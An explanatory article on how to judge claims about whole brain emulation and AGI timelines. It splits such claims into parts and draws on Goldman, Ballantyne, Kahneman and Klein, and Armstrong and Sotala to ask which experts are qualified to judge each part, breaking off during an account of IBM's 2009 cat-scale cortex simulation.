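# Who is qualified to judge claims about brain simulation and artificial general intelligence

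## What do claims about brain simulation and AGI assert, and what knowledge does each part need?

A brain simulation is a computer model that reproduces some activity of all or part of a brain, at any level of detail. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary widely. Researchers, executives and commentators confidently claim that a human brain will one day run on a computer, that AGI will arrive within a few years, or that it is already here. Such claims mix neuroscience, computing, philosophy and forecasting, and nobody is expert in all four. Few people specialise even in brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly, and probably fewer than 5,000 even with the neighbouring parts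 of neuroscience, hardware and software included.

Brain simulation and AGI overlap less than their shared terms, such as "neuron" and "network", suggest. A company could build AGI without copying any brain, and even a perfect copy of a mouse's brain would not be AGI. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a plain-language companion to the longer survey, also distinguishes modern AI architectures from brain models.

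### Simulation, emulation and AGI

Much of the vocabulary for copying brains comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007. A simulation, in their usage, mimics a system's outward results. An emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some suitable level of description. They also put this formally. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, f the rule that turns that state and the inputs I into the next state, and g the rule that turns the state into output:

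x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once one pairs each model state with a brain state. Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system tiny initial differences grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

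A whole brain emulation is a simulation that copies one particular brain's causal structure closely enough to behave as that brain would. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

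An emulation needs a connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The map alone does not run. Calling an emulation "whole" also requires a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues require at least 90% of the brain's neurons, while their web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets the threshold at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume.

The vocabulary of AGI is much less settled. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's popularity to researchers of the late 1990s and early 2000s who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Early tests of AGI included physical tasks, such as walking into a stranger's house and making coffee. Mitchell notes that the common definitions dropped physical tasks when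 robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry.

One definition of AGI, from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and tests for this with the cognitive batteries that psychologists use on people. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that runs from "No AI" through "Emerging" and "Competent" to "Superhuman".

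Two of these definitions give different results for the same generation of chatbots. On the DeepMind ladder, ChatGPT counted as "emerging AGI" because it was equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of nonphysical tasks. By the well-educated-adult standard, neither GPT-4 nor the stronger GPT-5 qualified. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that this standard demands parity across the whole range of abilities, while the models' profile was "jagged", high on knowledge and severely deficient in long-term memory storage, among other things. So two people could agree on everything these systems did and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Applying the charter's definition would require evidence about jobs, and someone would first have to decide whether physical work such as plumbing counts.

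Some researchers reject the idea of general intelligence behind claims about AGI. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines, because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities conflict, as in young children, who learn fast but plan badly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues similarly that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and so cannot be the standard for generality. If they are right, "AGI is near" has no clear content to assess. Answering this objection requires knowledge of cognition, which skill at building language models does not provide.

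### Four kinds of claim

"We will be able to emulate a brain" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one may be worthless for another.

A claim about brain simulation or AGI may assert that it is possible in principle. The evidence for this is mostly argument. Sandberg and Bostrom start from the physical Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) can compute every function a physical system can compute. If brain activity is such a function, a computer can in principle reproduce it. They add that this does not show the computation is feasible. Philosophers of mind and theorists of computation can assess this reasoning roughly as well as anyone who works with brain tissue.

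A stronger claim is that a particular method would suffice, for example that a connectome plus simple model neurons would reproduce an animal's behaviour. Only experiments can support such a claim. Sandberg and Bostrom borrow the idea of a "falsifiable design" from the writer Nick Szabo, who says that anyone proposing a technology nobody has built should list the untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them. Without such a list, an outside judge has little basis for assessing a method.

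A timeline forecast predicts the date by which AGI or a brain emulation will exist. It depends on rates of progress, funding and institutions as well as the technical question, so its evidence consists of trends and the forecaster's past accuracy. Technical expertise, such as knowledge of electron microscopy, gives no special insight into what governments will fund in 2045.

Lastly, someone may claim that brain simulation or AGI has already been achieved. Judging this requires a definition and a test. It is the only kind of claim that people can check now, provided the owners let others examine the system.

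Speakers often combine these claims. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now think human brain emulation is a matter of "when, not if", and that it is likely a few decades away. The first part claims that emulation is possible, and arguably that known methods are sufficient, while the second forecasts a timeline. One of the institute's own scientists worked on the more cautious 2025 survey, in which Zanichelli and colleagues describe which biological details an emulation needs as an open, strictly empirical question. "Not if" seems too strong while that question remains open.

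### "A human brain will be emulated by 2060"

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and running the model, with validation as a supporting technology. Finding the right judge requires a slightly finer division into six parts.

**Scanning.** The workshop's consensus was that a scan would need a resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres. Current methods reach this only in dead tissue, which technicians chemically preserve, slice and image. The largest human sample imaged at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. Software found some 16,000 cells in it, and the original release included 104 that people had proofread, which took more than three and a half hours each. At that pace, proofreading the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150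 million people.

The forecast therefore depends on automation, and some evidence supports it. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per reconstructed neuron at about $16,500 for the original map of the worm *C. elegans* and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. For the mouse, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and a further $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues say that newer AI methods reduce the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for cubic-millimetre volumes. Microscopists and connectome researchers can judge whether the images are good enough, but judging how far automation will go requires expertise in machine learning as much as in their fields.

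**The level of detail that matters.** A program can emulate an old computer by copying what happens to its bits, without modelling the currents in its transistors. This is possible because small-scale events can vary without changing the course of larger-scale ones, which physicists call scale separation. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that brain emulation is infeasible unless there is such a separation somewhere between atoms and the whole brain. They list eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum effects.

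In an informal poll, the workshop's attendees mostly chose levels 4 to 6, which run from networks of spiking neurons, through ion channels and membrane currents, to the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters. Two attendees were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that an emulation might need elements of levels 8 and 9, the states and locations of protein complexes, at least at first. These were educated guesses from a small group that included the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord as well as neuroscientists. In the later survey, Zanichelli and colleagues still say that researchers poorly understand the importance of glial cells, neuromodulators, gap junctions and specific proteins. Experimental neuroscientists are the people to ask about which details an emulation needs, but they don't know yet.

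**Models of neurons.** The simplest spiking model treats a cell as a leaky electrical circuit that fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations track separate sodium and potassium currents, and compartment models divide the cell into pieces, each with its own currents. Choosing a model is easier than setting its parameters, because a slice of dead tissue shows where a synapse is but not how it behaves. Holler and colleagues found that a synapse's size predicts its strength in one region of mouse cortex, but Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that the general problem of inferring function from structure remains unsolved.

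Recording from the living brain would help, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the same authors consider full coverage of a human brain permanently out of reach. Different settings of a model can also produce the same output, so a good match does not prove the settings are right. Computational neuroscientists and electrophysiologists can judge this part.

The **computing power** needed to simulate a brain depends almost entirely on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) a real-time emulation would need, and the year in which a million dollars would buy that much processing if computing trends continued.

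| Level of detail | FLOPS needed | Year, on the supercomputer trend | Year, on the ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking networks | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5: ion channels and currents | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6: metabolites | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The faster trend puts all three levels before 2060, while the slower one puts only the first before then. The web edition of the 2025 survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10^19 operations per second and 1–3 petabytes of memory, and identifies memory and the links between processors as the main bottlenecks. Computer engineers can judge these claims, but only after a neuroscientist has told them which level applies.

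Lu and colleagues have run a human-sized brain simulation, with 86 billion neurons, on 14,012 graphics processors. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. It is not an emulation, because no human connectome exists and the team estimated the wiring from brain scans that divide the tissue into cubes three millimetres across.

**Validation.** The activity in that model correlated with measured brain activity at 0.75 across the cortex. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the measurements came from functional MRI, which averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the team had tuned the model by comparing it with such data. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a much harder test, in which researchers train an animal, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation still has the trained response. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field lacks standard criteria, and they want tests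 of behaviour in a simulated body and of responses to controlled disturbances. Experimenters who study that animal's behaviour are well placed to design these tests, with statisticians to check that the test data are independent.

**Whether the copy would be the same mind.** Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between an emulation that behaves like one particular brain, one that has conscious experience, and one that continues the original person. They set the last two aside as philosophical, and Zanichelli and colleagues do not address consciousness or the preservation of personality either. The answers depend largely on whether functionalism is true, the view that a mind is a set of functions that could run on different physical materials. A functionalist could still doubt that a copy is the same person, particularly if the original is still alive. Philosophers of mind and of personal identity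 can assess these arguments, which brain scans cannot settle. Researchers who want to test drugs on an emulation can ignore the question, but it is central for people who hope to survive as one.

### What the parts do to the whole

Suppose a reader assigns a probability to each part. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. Each row assumes that the rows above it have come true.

| Part of the claim, by 2060 | Who can judge it | Invented probability |
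|---|---|---|
| Someone scans a whole human brain finely enough to map its synapses | Microscopists, connectome and machine-learning researchers | 0.6 |
| The scan captures the level of detail that matters | Experimental neuroscientists | 0.5 |
| Researchers can turn the scan into working model neurons | Computational neuroscientists, electrophysiologists | 0.5 |
| Computers can run the model | Computer engineers | 0.9 |
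| Tests show that it behaves as that brain would | Behavioural neuroscientists, statisticians | 0.7 |
| It is the same mind | Philosophers | 0.5 |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 0.09, and all six to about 0.05. A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so the whole claim is at most as likely as its least likely part, and usually less likely. If a chip designer proved that the computing part was certain, the five-part figure would rise from 0.09 to 0.11. If a neuroscientist instead proved that researchers could always turn such a scan into working neurons, it would double to 0.19. An eminent person's confidence about a part that was already likely should therefore hardly change anyone's mind about the whole claim.

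Multiplying the probabilities of each step is better for finding the doubtful part of a claim than for producing a forecast, because it can make the forecast too low. Parts of a project like this tend to succeed together. Sandberg and Bostrom expected rapid progress in one area to help the others, so if the scan succeeds, neuron models have probably improved too. Anyone who treats the steps as independent, or keeps splitting a claim into more of them, can push almost any forecast towards zero. There may also be other routes, such as the non-destructive scanning by tiny medical devices that the roadmap mentions, and each route raises the total probability.

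### "AGI will exist by 2030"

This claim breaks into a definition, present performance, a trend, the remaining obstacles and a date.

The definition of AGI comes first because it determines what the other parts are about. Psychologists who build tests can judge whether the "well-educated adult" is a coherent standard, while OpenAI's definition would need labour economists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the well-educated adult standard leaves open whether performance on request is enough, which matters for a system that answers well but never starts anything by itself.

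Specialists in human and machine testing can judge present performance. They have to check whether a score means the same thing for a machine as for a person. In Scientific American, Mitchell gives the example of the bar exam, which a model may pass by reproducing its training data without being able to do what a person with the same score could. Scores also go out of date. The jagged profile was found in models up to GPT-5, so anyone citing it against a later model has to rerun the tests.

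Establishing a trend requires applying the same measure over several years. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper from Google, says that the lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress, and proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities to measure against. Statisticians can judge whether a curve fits the data, but whether the trend will continue depends on obstacles such as long-term memory. A forecast that more of the same training will overcome an obstacle includes a claim that the method is sufficient, which machine-learning researchers and cognitive scientists are qualified to examine. Predicting a date also requires judging the effects of money, chips, electricity and regulation, and people with good forecasting records may do this better than engineers.

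Another example, again with invented numbers, gives a probability of 0.8 that the tests measure the right abilities, 0.7 that the trend holds until 2030, 0.5 that the obstacles are overcome, and 0.8 that nothing outside the laboratory causes a delay. The product is about 0.22. If the definition of AGI does not require long-term memory, and memory was the only serious obstacle, the 0.5 becomes 1 and the product rises to about 0.45. If the definition is "emerging AGI" on the DeepMind ladder, the claim needs no forecast, because "Levels of AGI" already placed ChatGPT at that level.

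## How can someone outside a field tell who is an expert in it?

Knowing that microscopists are qualified to judge brain scans doesn't help much when two of them disagree about a scan. Someone outside the field then has to decide whom to believe without being able to check the answer. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/two-expert problem.

In Goldman's strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a field and the skills to reach true answers to new questions in it. In his weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence and what the leading researchers make of it, but may have reached the wrong conclusions. Outsiders can usually hope to identify only the weaker kind of expert in brain emulation and AGI, because nobody yet knows which conclusions are true.

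Scientists who assess each other can start from their own views of the subject. A novice either has no views or has no confidence in them. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good the witness's eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could serve as similar checks on experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

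### What a novice can check

A novice can't check most of what is in the arguments, even though they are the natural place to start. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only an expert can tell whether it is true. "Gap junctions matter to this circuit" is esoteric to most people, but they can check a statement like "the company has not released its data." Even a novice who accepts the evidence may not be able to judge how strongly it supports the conclusion.

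A novice can see how two experts argue with each other. If one answers all the evidence her opponent brings, and he never answers hers, she probably knows more. Goldman thinks this is a reasonable sign, though not a conclusive one. It fails when her answers are bad, because a novice can see that she replied but not whether the reply is sound. Speed and polish are worse signs, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

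Credentials are appraisals by other experts. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because the people who award a degree check that the student has mastered the methods and believes the facts that they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the field that awards it. Goldman's example is the mental health profession, which takes credentials seriously, although the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that the scientific evidence for its expertise was doubtful. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler also require experts to show superior performance that they can reproduce. They note that some researchers skip this requirement and choose experts by reputation.

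Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest for an outsider to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is large enough that a reader should want to know who paid for a report. It does not prove that the companies' reports were wrong, since a company may prefer to sponsor research on drugs that already look promising.

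This evidence is less useful when both experts have something to gain. An AI executive benefits if investors believe AGI is near, and a neuroscientist applying for a mapping grant benefits if the funder believes maps lead to emulations. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, and a novice who compares two researchers from the same field will not notice.

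Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. He argues that a novice can sometimes check an expert's past answers, because a question that only experts can answer at one time may be easy for anyone to answer later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. An expert who keeps getting such questions right must know something that other people don't. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right drug from tens of thousands.

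If an expert has a good, verified record, a novice can also use it to assess people who have no record, because those the expert trains or vouches for probably share some of the same knowledge. But often no record exists, or a novice can't get access to it. Nobody has a record of predicting human brain emulations, so a novice has to look at a forecaster's record on other questions and decide whether those required the same skill.

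Goldman does not claim that these five kinds of evidence will settle every dispute, and he describes his conclusion as mixed. The later *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees that novices have little chance of settling the disputed question themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts instead will reliably lead them to a better judgement.

### When more experts mean more evidence

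Goldman shows, with a short calculation, that counting the experts on each side helps an outsider choose between them only if the experts' judgements are at least partly independent.

Let H be a claim, for example that models of spiking neurons are detailed enough to emulate a mouse. When a novice learns that expert X believes H, the novice should multiply the odds of H by this ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

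If X would believe H 75% of the time when it is true and 25% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 3. X's word therefore triples the odds. If expert Y then agrees, the novice should multiply again, but by a ratio that takes X's opinion into account:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. The odds also stay the same if Y goes along with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, but is no more likely to do so when X is right than when X is wrong, because the two probabilities are still equal.

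Starting from even odds, agreement among three experts can therefore shift the odds by very different amounts. The middle row uses an invented ratio of 1.5 for experts who are only partly independent.

| The second and third experts | Calculation | Odds of H | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge independently | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Partly follow the first | 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 6.75 to 1 | 87% |
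| Merely follow the first | 3 × 1 × 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

Adding a hundred more followers would leave the last row at 75%. A small group can also outweigh a large one. If two independent experts reject H and a leader with fifty followers accepts it, the odds are 9 to 3 against H. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, someone who knew how each group forms its beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists.

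Expert Y is partly independent of expert X if Y had some chance of noticing if X was wrong. Y could run a separate experiment, or could hear X's reasons, look for flaws that X had not considered, and agree only after failing to find any. Ten engineers who repeat the computing estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap add no support for them unless some of the ten have checked the working.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could treat experts as independent until they have evidence otherwise. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field so often learn from the same third person. His objection seems right for brain emulation, a small field where many of the researchers know each other.

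Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but denies that agreement between experts who are not independent is always worthless. He argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. For example, if an expert's followers chose him after checking his past predictions, the size of his following is evidence that he is reliable. This would justify giving more weight to his word, though not counting each follower as another witness.

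### Talking like an expert

Goldman's novice stays outside the field, but Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, study people who have partly entered it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work and add to it, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field competently with its practitioners without being able to do the work. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners over a long time, not just by reading about the field. A specialist journalist or the manager of a large scientific project may have it.

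Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an imitation game, adapted from the one Alan Turing proposed for machines. A judge who belongs to the field sends written questions to a hidden practitioner and a hidden pretender, then tries to tell them apart. If judges do no better than chance, the pretender has interactional expertise. In early experiments, judges had trouble picking out colour-blind people who pretended to see colours normally, but usually caught people without perfect pitch who pretended to have it. Collins and Evans attribute the difference to immersion, since colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, while few people grow up surrounded by talk of perfect pitch.

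Collins, a scholar who studied gravitational-wave physicists, also took the test. He and a physicist answered the same seven questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins. This is impressive, but the test covered only one outsider and seven questions, and Collins had studied these physicists for decades.

Some critics doubt how much the game measures. The philosophers Evan Selinger and Hubert Dreyfus argued that Collins underrates how much bodily experience contributes to understanding a practice, so a person could learn to say the right things without understanding them as well as a practitioner does. This objection is stronger now that language models can write fluently about almost any field. Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne, who study science and public policy, objected to the wider project of sorting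 people by expertise. They argued that public disputes are often partly about which questions matter, and therefore about whose expertise is relevant. The dispute over how to define AGI is an example.

A novice can't run an imitation game, because the judge must come from inside the field. But a novice can check whether practitioners treat the outsider as someone worth arguing with. Being able to talk competently with practitioners is also a realistic standard for claims that span several fields, since someone who works in neuroscience, computing, philosophy or forecasting might learn to do so with people in the other three.

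### Experts outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) studies experts who pass judgement on fields in which they lack competence. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and carelessness.

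Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. By this standard, Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day even though many of his views were wrong. Because experts can be wrong, this definition is easier to apply than Goldman's strong sense when the truth is still unknown. It also explains how trespassers go wrong, since they may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions on questions outside their field, but not to their investigating those questions.

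Pauling's mistake is easy to see because medicine and chemistry are separate fields. Such mistakes are harder to see with what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Free will was once mainly a question for philosophers, but neuroscientists and psychologists now have relevant evidence. Anyone who answers such a question from within a single field is trespassing, perhaps without noticing. Whether a human brain will be emulated by 2060 and whether AGI will exist by 2030 are both hybridized questions, so almost everyone who answers either one confidently is trespassing.

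One of three defences that Ballantyne considers for a trespasser is that the other field has no relevant evidence. This is a good reason to ignore astrologers, but it is hard to know that a field is worthless without first learning a lot about it. Another defence is that evidence from the trespasser's own field already settles the question. A trespasser who claims this needs to explain why other competent people are still arguing about it.

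He expects trespassers to argue most often that their skills transfer to the new field, and he looks to psychology for evidence. In a 1941 experiment, repeating one from 1908, schoolboys shot a BB gun at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. The two tasks were very similar, though, and other studies found that skills often fail to transfer when tasks are less alike. People who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same structure. In another study, researchers asked middle-school pupils how old a ship's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, and about three quarters gave a number. They had used a skill that works on most school problems without noticing that this one could not be solved.

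These experiments show that success in one field is weak evidence of success in another, and that people working outside their field may be poor judges of whether their skills have transferred. Ballantyne adds that people who know little about a subject tend to be bad at noticing how little they know. The experiments mostly involved children and puzzles, though, so they don't show that a physicist's skills are useless in neuroscience.

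Ballantyne suggests three remedies for experts who judge questions outside their own field. They can acquire competence in the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when he learned enough neuroscience to assess claims that free will is an illusion. They can retreat to a narrower or conditional claim. A chip designer isn't qualified to say that a human brain will run on a computer, but can say that a machine of a certain size could run one if spiking networks are detailed enough. Or they can work with people from the other field who will tell them when an answer sounds wrong. Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require trespassing on other fields, and that people should therefore not do it alone.

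Courts may need to be stricter. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that witnesses who stray outside their field are trespassing even if they admit they aren't speaking as experts. It adds that judges and jurors can often recognise trespassing from a witness's credentials and track record. The first point also applies to interviews, since a famous physicist's prediction of the date of AGI will make headlines even if it begins with "this isn't my field, but".

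Other writers think Ballantyne's rule is too restrictive. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers suppose. But they also require a trespasser to know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking seriously the existing debate in the other field. The blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never shows that trespassing is bad for society on balance. This criticism is fair, because his public examples are mostly people who went wrong, and he does not count the cases in which an outsider noticed something insiders had missed. His argument does give trespassers, and anyone relying on their reputations, reason to be less confident.

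### Tasks that make experts reliable

Even competent people do some tasks badly. Shanteau (1992) noted in *Competence in experts* that researchers who studied decisions had found experts to be poor judges, while those who studied thinking had found them to be very good. He pointed out that the first group had mostly looked at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and the second at fields whose subject matter stays the same, such as physics. He concluded that differences between the tasks explained much of the disagreement.

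His review found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, livestock judges and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others.

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that skilled intuition has two requirements. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice and good feedback to learn them. Kahneman had spent much of his career exposing errors of judgement, while Klein had spent much of his studying the successes of experts. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. By Goldman's standard, their agreement therefore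 counts for more than agreement between two allies would.

Burning buildings meet both conditions. There are usually signs that a floor is about to collapse, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. Nurses in a neonatal unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, using cues they could not at first describe. Stock prices don't meet the first condition, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it. Long-range political forecasting doesn't either. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the task rather than the experts, because small accidents can change large events. For example, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

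Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he infected his patients and made his predictions come true. A researcher risks a similar mistake by tuning a brain model until it matches the recordings and then counting the match as a success.

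A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgment is reliable. Kahneman and Klein say that people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy or redundant. They recommend looking at how regular the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it. They also expect most professionals to be reliable at only some of their tasks, as weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. In the same way, a machine-learning engineer soon finds out whether a training run has worked, and a connectome researcher can check whether the software traced a neuron correctly, but neither has had any practice at predicting the arrival of AGI.

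### Forecasting AI as a task for experts

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected these findings in a table of ten task properties and applied it to forecasts of human-level AI. The first two columns below paraphrase their table. They explicitly judged only some of the properties, so several entries in the last column are inferences from their general argument.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when | Forecasting the date of AGI |
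|---|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | It keeps changing | Bad: methods and funding keep changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour | Unclear |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree about it | Bad: definitions of AGI differ |
| The problem is more predictable | It is less predictable | Bad, especially if AGI needs new ideas |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | Good |
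| The task is repetitive | The task is unique | Bad: AGI will arrive for the first time only once |
| They get feedback | They get none | Bad for the date itself |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible | Mixed: computing trends are measurable, the remaining obstacles less so |
| The problem divides into parts | It does not | Good, if the forecaster takes the trouble |
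| Aids such as formal models are common | They are rare | Mixed: some forecasters use models |

Armstrong and Sotala found only one property clearly in the forecasters' favour, that people expect and allow errors. They considered the lack of feedback the most serious problem. Someone who predicts AGI in thirty years may retire before learning whether the prediction was right. Their assessment fits their comparison of past forecasts, in which experts' predictions did not visibly differ from those of non-experts.

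The table covers how people approach a task as well as the task itself, so forecasters can improve their position. Armstrong and Sotala recommend dividing the problem into parts, building a model that others can inspect, and making interim predictions. Interim predictions are easier to make now than in 2012 because new AI systems and test results appear every few months. A researcher who has repeatedly predicted next year's results has had some feedback. This feedback helps more with a forecast for the next two years than with one for 2050, and it does not resolve disagreements about the definition.

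Disagreement among experts is a good reason not to pick one of them and treat that person's view as the field's. Armstrong and Sotala also argue that when large numbers of experts disagree, their opinions can't come from their skills and experience, since others with the same training have reached the opposite view. This goes too far, because doctors who disagree about a diagnosis may all have ruled out a hundred others that a layperson would consider.

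One suggestion for judging forecasts by people outside the field is to ignore the forecaster's name. A reader can ask whether the argument would be as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If not, the reader is relying on a reputation unrelated to the subject.

### Steady work or new ideas

How predictable AGI is depends partly on the kind of progress still needed. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which takes a lot of money and hard work, from progress by insight, which takes an idea nobody has had yet. People are fairly good at predicting grind. For example, video games take a great deal of creative work, but their publishers' release dates are not usually absurd, even if they are often too optimistic. Moore's law, the long-running trend of more transistors on a chip, is the extreme case, in which the work of many thousands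 of engineers averages out to a smooth curve.

Insight is much harder to forecast. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers, even though they know exactly what they are trying to prove. If AGI requires new ideas, forecasters don't know what those ideas are or how many there are. The outlook would be better if any one of several ideas were enough, but a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming so.

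Forecasts based on grind aren't necessarily reliable. Many predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection took the form "computers will match the brain's processing power in a certain year, so AI will arrive then". The trend in computing may be reliable, but the conclusion follows only if computing power is all that's missing. The forecasters often left out that step. A chip engineer can defend the trend but has no special knowledge of whether anything else is missing.

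Armstrong and Sotala thought that whole brain emulation was one of the few cases where someone had argued convincingly that continued work would be enough, without new ideas. The argument is strongest for scanning, where the remaining work is mostly more of what researchers already do. It is weaker for turning a scan into working simulated neurons, because nobody yet knows whether that problem needs more measurements or a new idea. A microscopist can therefore predict when a mouse brain will be completely scanned much more reliably than when it will be emulated.

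## Who was right in the disputes over large brain simulations?

Enough time has passed to check who was right in some of the fiercest arguments about brain simulation. Between 2009 and 2015, specialists argued publicly over an IBM simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's complexity, and the Human Brain Project, for which the European Union announced about €1 billion. The neuroscientist Henry Markram made accusations in one of these disputes and faced them in a later one.

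### IBM's "cat-scale" cortex

In November 2009 a team at IBM led by the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation that exceeded the scale of a cat's cerebral cortex. Modha (2009) wrote on his website that the model had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses and ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. He gave various figures for its speed, from 83 to 1,000 times slower than real time.

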